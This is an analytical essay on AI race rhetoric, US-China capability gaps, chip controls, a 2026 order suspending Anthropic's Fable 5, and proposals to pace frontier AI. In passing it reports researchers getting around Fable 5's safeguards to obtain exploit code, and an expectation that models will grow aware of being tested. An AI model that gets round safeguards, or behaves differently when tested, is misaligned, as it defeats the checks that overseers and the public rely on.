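| AI research | Possibly a growing lead in capability | Slowly if methods and models stay secret | Potentially everyone | Very little without access to the company |
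| Cyber operations | A large but brief advantage | Probably within months | Owners and users of vulnerable systems | Test results, but not every attack |
| Science | Credit, or a patent lasting years | Within months once researchers publish | Trial patients, or anyone if the result is a weapon | Published results and clinical trials, but not withheld work |
| Materials | Little without manufacturing | A recipe can spread quickly, but factories take years | Mostly workers, customers and neighbours | Samples that other laboratories can test, and eventually products |

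## What changes when AI is treated as a matter of national security?

A government that restricts a medicine normally has to publish its reasons, hear objections and defend its decision in court, but one that expects an attack can skip most of these steps. In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the international relations scholars Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde used the term "securitisation" for the process that moves an issue from ordinary politics into emergency politics. Someone with authority declares that something people value, such as the state or its way of life, faces an existential threat, and asks for exceptional measures to protect it. If the audience agrees, leaders can break rules that would otherwise bind them, and anyone who wants to discuss drawbacks or alternatives seems to be wasting time.

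The threat may be real. Buzan and his co-authors were interested in what leaders can do once others accept that a threat exists. They generally preferred ordinary politics, where opponents can still argue, but accepted that some dangers require emergency action.

### How AI became a security issue

In Washington, technology executives and officials have made most of these declarations. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement that read "America Must Win the AI War," which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, addressed to Trump in January 2025. Such appeals usually present Chinese dominance of AI as a threat to American democracy. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China proposed an exceptional measure, building AGI through a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project, which produced the first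 atomic bombs.

U.S. officials have described AI as a race with China, but they don't all think AGI is imminent, and they have cited China to support opposite policies. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said the United States "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", in a clip played on Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026). But Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, has called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". Biden's government cited China when it restricted exports of advanced chips, while Trump's adviser David Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less reason to make its own. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America told Transformer that in Washington you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

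People who warn that superintelligence could kill everyone are also trying to securitise AI, but they want to protect humanity from AI no matter who builds it. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) quotes the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that a threat to humankind is logically also a threat to every nation. Trump's government has mostly preferred to present China as the threat. In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety", according to The Wall Street Journal.

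### The case for the framing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024) that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons. One of his examples was the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with much better technology defeated Iraq's large army in a 100-hour ground war. If AI speeds up weapons research enough, a similar gap might open within a few years. Amodei has compared a country without AI facing one that has it to medieval swordsmen facing Marines, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. If they are right, a country that comes second could lose its independence, and ordinary commercial regulation isn't designed to prevent that.

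It also matters which government has the advantage. A dictator normally depends on soldiers and police, some of whom may refuse orders. Aschenbrenner warned that AI could replace them with forces that never disobey, making the regime almost impossible to overthrow. In 2024, Amodei proposed a coalition of democracies that would build AI quickly and restrict its rivals' access to chips. It would share the benefits with countries that joined and use its military superiority to deter those that didn't. His 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, still calls for such a coalition.

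State protection could make it easier for AI developers to sustain a slower pace, because a lead is only useful if rivals can't steal it. Companies are poorly equipped to stop a foreign intelligence service, but a state can share secret information about threats and help investigate staff. Suppose American developers are six months ahead and want to spend four of those months on safety. If their models' weights stay secure, they will still be two months ahead afterwards. If a rival steals the weights on the first day, it gets the same model without the safeguards and has four months to improve it.

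Aschenbrenner also argued that a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on alignment when the most dangerous systems arrived, while a country only two months ahead would have no time to spare. On this view, moving quickly now would leave more time for safety work later.

Trump's AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race* (July 2025), declares that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and calls for fewer regulations, faster construction of data centres and more military use of AI. It also asks defence and intelligence agencies to help developers guard against hackers and disloyal insiders, and recommends research into understanding and controlling AI models. Treating AI as a matter of national security can therefore support safety work, particularly on dangers that a defence department already recognises.

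### The risks of race rhetoric

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, considered the risks of both talking about an AI race and being in one. They argued that deciding how AI should benefit everyone takes long and inclusive discussion, and that people who believe they are racing have little patience for it. Talking about a race can also help start a real one, in which competitors neglect safety and governance and conflict becomes more likely. Chatham House (2023) adds that governments might keep their ethical principles but come to value them as a way of getting ahead, which would give them little reason to keep a principle that slowed them down.

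Companies have used competition with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2024 a website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, publicly objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost, so it's hard to know how much the warnings about China mattered.

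Some claims about China have also been doubtful. According to a New Yorker report relayed by Transformer, Altman told US intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. China's AI Plus plan doesn't mention AGI or superintelligence, though the government may not publish its most sensitive plans.

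Defenders of "race" rhetoric can reply that a rival doesn't stop racing because Americans avoid the word. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh acknowledged that the language partly reflected real changes in strategy, including China's ambitions for leadership. But what one government says also affects what the other expects. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when Trump's government published the Action Plan. A Chinese participant said the plan's opening line made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. This is only one anecdote, but it is what we would expect in an assurance game.

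### The Manhattan trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the military argument for the sake of discussion. They assume that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage, and that governments understand this and want to survive. On those assumptions, China would see an American project as a threat to its existence and might attack data centres or chip factories to stop it.

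According to Katzke and Futerman, the United States could race to build superintelligence without a serious risk of war in only three cases. China might not realise what superintelligence could do, in which case the United States would have nobody to race. The project might stay secret, although its energy use, supply chains and staff would probably give it away. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be too close to leave time for safety. Racing would also produce no lasting lead if China could steal American research, and China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't.

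The same assumptions also increase the danger of losing control. A system that could defeat every foreign army could also defeat its owner's. To gain a decisive lead before anyone could respond, it would probably have to improve extremely fast, leaving its developers little time to work out how to control it. Even if they succeeded, the few people in charge of it would have enormous power over their country. Katzke and Futerman argue that such a project would probably undermine the liberal democracy it was meant to defend, and that a race would require developers to build the system quickly, secretly and "without public input".

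One paper concludes that states face an assurance game, which it calls a trust dilemma, and would prefer mutual restraint if they could verify that others were complying. But one of its examples shows why restraint is difficult. Suppose the United States puts the chance of losing control of its own superintelligence at 10%, and thinks there is a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as just as bad as a loss of control, it will build its own. At the same 10% risk of losing control, it would hold back only if it put the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10%.

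The risk of war may also be smaller than Katzke and Futerman suggest. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) agree in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that a race would be dangerous, but doubt that a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival over data centres while superintelligence still sounds like science fiction. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very fast.

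Supporters of racing could make the weaker claim that AI's military benefits will arrive gradually. A rival would then have less reason to attack, but coming second would also be less disastrous, which would weaken the case for exceptional measures. The argument for accepting almost any risk to win the race depends on the benefits arriving suddenly, which would also make the race more dangerous by giving a rival more reason to attack.

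Amodei proposes three limits that would partly address the worry about government power at home: accountability rules for autonomous weapons, a ban on their domestic use, and an end to the data-broker loophole in the rules on mass surveillance. These limits would depend on courts and legislators finding out what the government was doing, which is harder when a programme is secret.

### How large a lead would be enough?

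In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over authoritarian countries, and should therefore keep that lead as large as possible. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, objects that nobody says how large the lead needs to be. On a trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would put the United States further ahead and make it more comfortable with pacing. She asked how far ahead it needed to be, and nobody had a clear answer.

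Qian thinks the problem is partly psychological. When tests show that Chinese models are behind, people point to another Chinese advantage. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but this doesn't make up for its shortage of advanced chips. If a new advantage always replaces the last one, "get ahead first" becomes a permanent argument against regulating the speed of AI development. The United States could also widen its lead by using AI to accelerate AI research, which is one of the main things such regulation is supposed to slow down.

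There is a good argument that a government should keep a large lead as a margin for error, because nobody can measure the lead exactly, a rival may have hidden models, and a mistake could be impossible to reverse. But the margin needs a definite size, and those who promise to slow down later could say now how many months' lead they want and how many of those months they would spend on safety.

Qian's evidence about attitudes in Washington comes from conversations, so it doesn't show that American officials would find every lead too small. Amodei is also a partial counterexample, since he wants a larger national lead but has delayed his company's next model, though only by six weeks.

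### The missile gap

The missile gap of the late 1950s shows how a false belief about a rival can survive when the evidence against it is secret. In 1958 the columnist Joseph Alsop wrote that by 1961 the Soviet Union would have 1,000 intercontinental missiles and the United States 70. American intelligence agencies were less alarmed but still thought the Soviet Union could have 500 by about 1962. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

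President Dwight Eisenhower had reason to doubt it. American U-2 spy planes had been photographing parts of the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found very few signs of long-range missiles. He couldn't publish the photographs without admitting to the flights. The photographs also weren't conclusive, because the planes had covered only part of the country. Satellites began photographing the rest in August 1960, and by September 1961 the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, which was still too high.

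In February 1961 Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no missile gap, but the White House publicly denied this. Kennedy asked Congress for more missiles the next month. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles in underground silos and more than 600 missiles on submarines. The supposed gap was only one reason for the buildup. Missiles that could survive a surprise attack also made deterrence more reliable, and the Air Force had wanted many more. Still, the United States didn't slow down when it learned it was ahead, and Qian fears the same will happen with AI. In 1962 the Soviet Union put missiles in Cuba, partly to make up for its weakness, and by about 1970 it had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles.

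The comparison with AI is imperfect. Satellite photographs can settle how many launchers a country has, but Rendall and colleagues point out that AI "escapes easy counting" and that tests of its abilities are often inaccurate. Disagreements about AI could therefore last much longer. But outsiders can download and test many Chinese models, while American newspapers had no way to inspect Soviet missiles.

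Alsop also claimed that the United States was falling behind, while many of today's officials say it is ahead and must stay there. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes China as "trailing substantially", according to Brookings. Unlike a missile, an AI system can help design its successor, so a country that underestimates an AI rival may have less time to recover and has more reason to prepare for the worst. But racing against a rival's imaginary lead would also do more damage with AI, because an AI system can cause harm during development, while unfired surplus missiles mostly wasted money.

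### An order with no published reasons

When evidence is secret, officials can say that a danger is serious without showing why, and critics without access to the evidence can't show that it isn't. Eisenhower had the opposite problem, because his secret evidence supported the less alarming view and he couldn't use it in public.

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two versions of an AI model, without publishing its grounds. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for a small group of cyber defenders. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality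 in real time, so it cut off everyone.

By Anthropic's account, the letter cited national security authorities but didn't explain the specific concern, and officials gave their evidence only verbally. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives more detail. Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic says much weaker models could do the same. It still trained a filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though the filter also blocks harmless requests more often.

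The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Bove (2026) reports. Anthropic also promised to give the government expanded early access to future models and computing power for testing them.

The detailed account comes from a company with a product to sell, and the government has given outsiders little to compare it with. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that the government hadn't published the order, its reasons or its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law that lets the department privately tell a company that it needs an export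 licence. The department had often sent such letters about chips, but never one this broad. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls the order the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

The government didn't explain itself, so some observers suspected that officials were targeting Anthropic, which the Pentagon had labelled a supply-chain risk earlier in the year. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners. The request to OpenAI suggests a wider concern about powerful models, but it doesn't explain why only Anthropic had to withdraw a model already on sale.

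The order resembles the emergency politics that Buzan and his co-authors described, since the government acted without a public hearing or a vote. A national security official can stop a release in an afternoon, without waiting the months a legislature may need to write a rule. But the order also shows that a security framing doesn't always favour faster releases, since the same government that wanted fewer restrictions on AI took a leading American model off the market for more than two weeks.

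Officials had a good reason not to publish the technique, because attackers could have used it, but this doesn't justify keeping secret the legal basis or the standard a model has to meet. Unless these are public, other developers can't tell what would get their own models withdrawn, and the public can't debate whether the government is being too strict or too lenient. Anthropic says it supports a power to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". The suspension also made the company's claims harder to check, because independent researchers who relied on public access could no longer test Fable 5.

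## If the United States slowed down, would China take the lead?

An American slowdown might slow Chinese developers too, because they learn from American models and train on American chips. If so, each month of delay would shorten the American lead by less than a month. In claiming that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead, Amodei treats every month of delay as a month lost to China, which would be right if Chinese developers advanced at the same speed whatever Americans did.

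### How far behind is China?

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many tests into a single index of AI capability. On this index, every model at the frontier from 2023 to December 2025 was American, and Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven.

China's lag in months depends on whether one measures how long ago American models reached the level of Chinese ones or how long Chinese models would need to catch up. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, released in September 2025, scored about 145, a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed five months earlier. By December the best American model scored 154. The frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, and at that rate Chinese developers would need seven or eight months to gain the missing nine points. The scores are also uncertain, with Epoch's range for Qwen3-Max running from 140 to 153, a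 spread equivalent to about 11 months of progress.

Stanford HAI's much-quoted figure of 2.7%, from March 2026, is the gap between the scores of the best American and Chinese models on the voting website Arena, not a measure of time. War on the Rocks notes that the gap was 17% in 2023. Top Arena scores are around 1,500, so 2.7% is about 40 points, which means voters would prefer the American answer about 56% of the time. The percentage means little because the scores have no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would shrink to 1.6% even though no vote had changed.

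The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones, but only on hacking. On 70 short tasks, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 matched American models released four months before it. On simulated networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched a model released almost seven months before it. The gap had been six to ten months for most of 2025.

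AISI warned that this result didn't predict whether open models would repeat the large jump that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had made in April. So far they haven't. British and American government testers later found Moonshot's Kimi K3 well behind the leading American models at attacking software, The Decoder reports. Moonshot's own choice of tests had been kinder to it. On those, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in 12 of 35, according to scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

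### How Chinese developers follow American ones

In December, ChinaTalk estimated that China was six to seven months behind the United States, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow American work closely. ChinaTalk calls following closely "drafting", after the way cyclists save energy by riding behind the leader.

The best-known method is distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model many questions, records the answers and trains its own model to imitate them. American developers now use more than half their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, in which a model tries many solutions to find one that works. A rival that copies the solutions can skip much of the search. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own best model, and the small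 model's score on a maths test rose from 14.6% to 45.8%.

Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Anthropic had traced over 16 million exchanges to three Chinese firms using more than 24,000 accounts. By September, Anthropic had reported more than 180 million messages from five firms over five months. Anthropic competes with these firms and made the attributions itself.

A follower also knows which methods are worth trying. Several developers built their own reasoning models soon after OpenAI released o1, the first one. Followers can buy specialised data and practice tasks for their models months later, at a fraction of the original price. Ideas spread through papers, blog posts, gossip and researchers who change jobs. According to Epoch AI, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release, despite limited public information. Spies may steal research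 secrets or a model's weights, and a single theft of weights could close most of the gap at once.

Chinese developers also depend on American chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China rents nearly a quarter of its AI computing power abroad and gets another fifth from smuggled chips, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. 80,000 Hours describes a case in which four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia in 2025 with suitcases full of hard drives to train a model on about 300 rented servers.

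The estimate of 13 to 14 months rests largely on IFP's work. Leading American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, including what the Chinese developers rent abroad, and IFP calculates that this alone should put the Americans 13 months ahead. It estimates that distillation reduces this lead by about 6.5 months, leaving 6.5 months, which is close to what Epoch measures.

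The match is encouraging but not proof, because the same gap would appear if Chinese developers got more out of each chip. ChinaTalk considers this unlikely, since developers with more chips can run more experiments and should find more efficiency gains. However, the evidence on distillation is thin and comes partly from experiments like DeepSeek's.

### If Washington limited computing power or AI-run research

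A sixteenfold American advantage in computing power is four doublings, so IFP's 13-month lead works out at 3.25 months per doubling. Halving American computing power would therefore shorten the lead by 3.25 months, before any change in what China gains from copying. The table below applies this rule. Copying might always gain China 6.5 months, or it might always close half the gap, because a smaller lead leaves less to copy.

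| Computing power | Lead without copying | Lead if copying is worth 6.5 months | Lead if copying closes half the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| As now | 13 months | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| US halved | 9.8 | 3.3 | 4.9 |
| US halved, China loses a quarter | 11.1 | 4.6 | 5.5 |
| US cut by three quarters | 6.5 | 0 | 3.3 |

This fits ChinaTalk's conclusion that such limits would use up a sizable part of the lead but probably not all of it. The "loses a quarter" row approximates what would happen if China could no longer rent chips abroad.

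Ordinary safety regulation would cause far less delay. The November 2025 Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated that the American safety bills then under discussion, plus the next likely demands, would add 1–2% to the cost of training. By the same rule, losing 2% of computing power would cause a delay of about three days.

A long freeze would be much more dangerous. The table is based on computing power growing at the same rate in both countries after the cut. If the United States froze its total while China's doubled every year, the sixteenfold advantage would be gone in four years, and China could catch up well before then by copying.

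A limit on AI-run research is harder to assess. METR's work suggests that AI has made Anthropic's progress about 1.8 times as fast. If American developers gave up that help for six months, they would make six months of progress, measured at the speed of work without AI, instead of 10.8. Chinese developers working at that same speed wouldn't catch up, but if AI made them 1.3 times as fast (an invented figure), they would make 7.8 months of progress and cut the lead by 1.8 months.

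Chinese developers may already have some help from AI in their research. The Chinese company MiniMax claims its M2.7 model assisted in its own training, according to CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank. ChinaTalk finds that China is closest to the United States in coding by AI agents, the skill AI research needs most. If the United States alone banned AI-run research, it would give up an advantage in the area where China is best placed to use its own AI systems.

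### If companies waited longer before each release

Developers could instead keep building at full speed but hold each finished model back for longer. ChinaTalk allows roughly two months for the time models spend inside the companies before release. If American developers now take that long to release a finished model, and Chinese developers match it seven months after release, the American lead is seven months in released models and nine in finished ones.

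Now suppose the Americans add six months to every wait. The result depends on how much Chinese developers need fresh American models to learn from:

| How far the delay sets China back | Lead in released models | Lead in finished models |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 7 months | 15 months |
| Three months | 4 | 12 |
| Not at all | 1 | 9 |

ChinaTalk's estimate of how much drafting helps Chinese developers supports the top row, where the delay leaves the United States' lead in released models unchanged and widens its lead in finished ones. Even if Chinese developers don't need American models at all, the United States keeps its nine-month lead in finished models, because it keeps building them during the delay.

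It would take about a year to find out which row of the table is right. Chinese developers would start with a stock of released American models that they hadn't yet matched. After six months without a new American release, they would be about a month behind the best public American model, however much they depended on American models. A dependent rival would stall only after that, and the gap would then reopen. A government that judged the policy by public rankings might abandon it just before it began to work.

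American developers are trying to make their models harder to distill. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new safeguards have cut the data that distillers collect by 90–99%, and OpenAI says testers' success rate at recovering its models' hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. If these measures keep working, the American lead should grow even without a delay, but a later delay would set China back less because Chinese developers would already be learning less from each release. ChinaTalk doubts that the measures will be enough. Even if a company hides its model's reasoning, a customer who uses the model to write software still sees the code and most of the steps the model takes.

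Withholding models from release gives testers and cyber defenders more time, but it doesn't slow the growth of capabilities, so it doesn't pace development. It also means outsiders can't see the strongest systems.

### Reasons to think China would gain more

Chinese developers may be less dependent than ChinaTalk estimates. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Moonshot credits Kimi K3's improvement to changes in its architecture and denies that distillation was responsible, though it would probably deny this even if it were true. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* makes the stronger point that distillation helps enormously with some skills and much less with others, and that most of it is routine data cleaning. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double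 without distillation, but the Hindustan Times article that quotes him puts the current gap at only three to six months. At the lower end of that range, a six-month delay would set China back by about three months, and the lead in released models would shrink to four months.

A slowdown would also change the gap. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *“How many months are Chinese models behind” is the wrong question*, argue that the relevant gap is the one that would exist *during* a slowdown, which depends on China's own chips, talent and data. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, but many of them work in America. Of 100 Chinese-origin researchers who were at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, according to research cited in Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

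China's abundant electricity helps less than it seems to, because industry uses almost two thirds of it, as Qian notes. China's manufacturing is a better reason to think it could take the lead. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI “race”?* (2026) says that China leads in physical AI, which includes robots. Astral Codex Ten describes a Chinese strategy of accepting weaker models and using them sooner in factories, robots and drones. If power comes mainly from using AI widely, China could lead without having the best model. But a few months' lead at the frontier would then matter less, so the United States would lose less by slowing down.

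Chinese open models could win users while American companies wait. Williams (2026), in *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership*, warns that the frontier models America has bet on could be losing ground to cheaper open ones. In AISI's tests, a long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A business abroad that builds its products on a free Chinese model during a six-month delay may not switch back. But popularity hasn't yet brought Chinese developers much money. 80,000 Hours reports that the top six together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn.

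Open models also limit how much the United States can improve safety by slowing down alone. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping the government testers with attacks, and anyone who downloads an open model can remove its safeguards. Defenders therefore lose their head start when a Chinese developer publishes an equally capable model.

A slowdown of a few months probably wouldn't put China ahead, especially if American companies kept building and only delayed releases. There is a real risk if the slowdown lasts several years, because China would have time to make more of its own chips.

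### What chip controls do to the lead, and to trust

The United States and the Netherlands have kept the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China since 2019. Since December 2024, American rules have also barred sales to China of the fast memory that AI chips need. Under IFP's rule, doubling China's computing power would shrink the American lead as much as halving America's own computing power. Trump's former adviser David Sacks said that with a lead of only six to nine months "every month counts", yet he pushed to loosen restrictions on sales of Nvidia's chips abroad.

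As of early December 2026, the United States is tightening its controls on China's access to advanced chips. On 19 November a Commerce Department rule took effect that covers certain overseas data centres renting large amounts of advanced computing power to Chinese companies. Guidance published on 1 December gives some operators already doing this until 17 February 2027 to get permission, which officials will decide case by case. Nvidia said on 30 November that it had deployed technology to track its chips' locations, and Congress is considering several bills to tighten controls further. The main exception is the H200, a less advanced Nvidia chip that Washington approved for sale to China in January, but Beijing has in effect blocked imports of it to protect Chinese chipmakers.

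The new rule may already be affecting Chinese developers. Zhipu expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but a source told Reuters the restrictions could delay it to early 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing power. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that China's gap with the United States could grow to nine months. Some of the warnings may be lobbying. When Chinese AI leaders complained of chip shortages in January, one analyst suspected they wanted Beijing to let them buy H200 chips, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026).

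Controls also push China to replace American chips. The bank UBS expects Chinese companies to supply nearly 90% of the country's AI processors in 2028, up from 40% in 2025. Quality is still a problem, and only a fifth of the advanced memory from the Chinese firm CXMT is usable. Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for showing whether Chinese hardware can handle long training runs. The extra lead from controls may therefore be temporary, which is a reason to use it for safety work soon.

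Chip controls may also make China less willing to slow down itself. Chinese commentators have noticed that Amodei asks for a slower pace and tighter controls in the same essay. Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026) quotes Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, who told the Global Times that American companies "all want others to slow down while they keep running". Sputnik and the Global Times are both state outlets, so the quote is evidence of an argument that Beijing allows and may encourage, not of what Chinese leaders privately believe. But the suspicion is reasonable, because an American slowdown that lasts only as long as controls keep China behind looks, from Beijing, much like an attempt to make the American lead permanent. A country that is far behind could still gain from an agreement that holds the leader back, and Washington could offer access to chips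 in return. That offer will be worth less once China can make enough good chips of its own.

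## Can companies agree on a slower pace, or must the law set it?

A developer can lawfully slow down by itself, and rivals can share safety methods or jointly ask Congress to limit the pace of development. But if rivals agree among themselves to train more slowly, American courts might treat them as a cartel. Their agreement also wouldn't bind a company that refused to join. The main proposals of 2026 therefore rely on government help, although the American laws passed so far mostly require developers to disclose information and do little to slow them directly.

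### What each proposal would slow

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier developers signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" (quoted by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*) for slowing automated AI development if that becomes necessary, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down now. OpenAI and Anthropic have both endorsed the statement.

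Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. Companies would first admit outside evaluators. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where the law hinders this. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He argued that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much about dangerous behaviour from them. He thinks researchers can learn a lot from today's models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wants companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation is slow.

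His November essay outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed two principles in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. The first is that how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people should be subject to limits, which can change over time. The second is that developers should have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The test for passing the first threshold would focus on monitorability, or how well people can follow what a model is doing.

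| Proposal | What it would slow | Trigger | Who checks | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter | Automated AI development, if necessary | Left open | Tools still to be developed | Left open |
| Amodei, September | Growth in capabilities | Safety work falling behind | Embedded evaluators | Companies at first, then governments |
| Amodei, November | Use of new models to build their successors, and frontier progress generally | For the wait, completion of a new frontier model | Auditors and embedded evaluators | A government agency, under a law |
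| Altman and Brockman | Progress past agreed thresholds | Reaching a threshold without sufficient safeguards | Left open | Left open |

Amodei's wait would apply even if models passed every test. An older scheme, proposed in Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* (2023), would have a developer pause certain work whenever its model failed a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers would be told, pause related work, and resume only once adequate precautions were in place. A failed test gives everyone a concrete reason to stop, but the scheme depends on the test catching the danger. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when they are being tested, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*.

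### Evaluators inside the companies

Under Amodei's plan, a developer gives a team from an organisation such as METR ongoing access similar to an employee's. The team compares what the company says about its training, releases and safeguards with what its staff and systems do. It reports incidents and helps assess whether the models, and the processes that train them, are aligned. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages about its models, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

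Evaluators could also detect cheating quickly, which restraint depends on in Fudenberg and Koh's model. If two rivals promise not to use their newest models for research, an evaluator at each company could inspect the records of what those models did and check whether the company kept its promise.

Amodei compares the arrangement to banking, where some supervisors work alongside a bank's employees. But American bank examiners can legally demand records, and their agencies can order a bank to change its practices, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to it in October. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi writes that developers haven't provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

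Access is also of limited use if the evaluator can't report what it finds. Anthropic, for example, removed much of the most informative evidence from METR's published assessment. A law could let evaluators give confidential details to a government agency while publishing their conclusions. It would also have to deal with developers choosing lenient evaluators. According to The Decoder, a legislative framework Anthropic proposed in June would require an independent evaluator with no financial ties to the developer, and a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies.

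### The wait before a new model builds the next

Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days after a developer finishes training a model that advances the frontier, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). During that time, staff and evaluators would study the model, and the developer couldn't use it in research to make future models more capable. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor.

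An example with invented numbers shows what this would do. Suppose a new model takes six months of work at today's speed, and each model doubles the speed of research once it's allowed to help. Older models keep working during the wait. The table gives the month in which the developer finishes each model, treating 14 days as half a month.

| Model | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
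| First | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 9 | 9.25 | 10 | 10.5 |
| Third | 10.5 | 11 | 12.5 | 13.5 |
| Fourth | 11.25 | 12 | 14 | 15 |

A 90-day wait delays the fourth model by almost four months, while Anthropic's current 14-day wait delays it by about three weeks. Even with the longer wait, the fourth model arrives only a month and a half after the third, while people are still studying the third. The wait therefore spreads the acceleration over a longer period but doesn't stop it. An agency could extend the wait as models arrived faster, or Congress could add a limit on frontier progress itself, which is Amodei's fifth principle.

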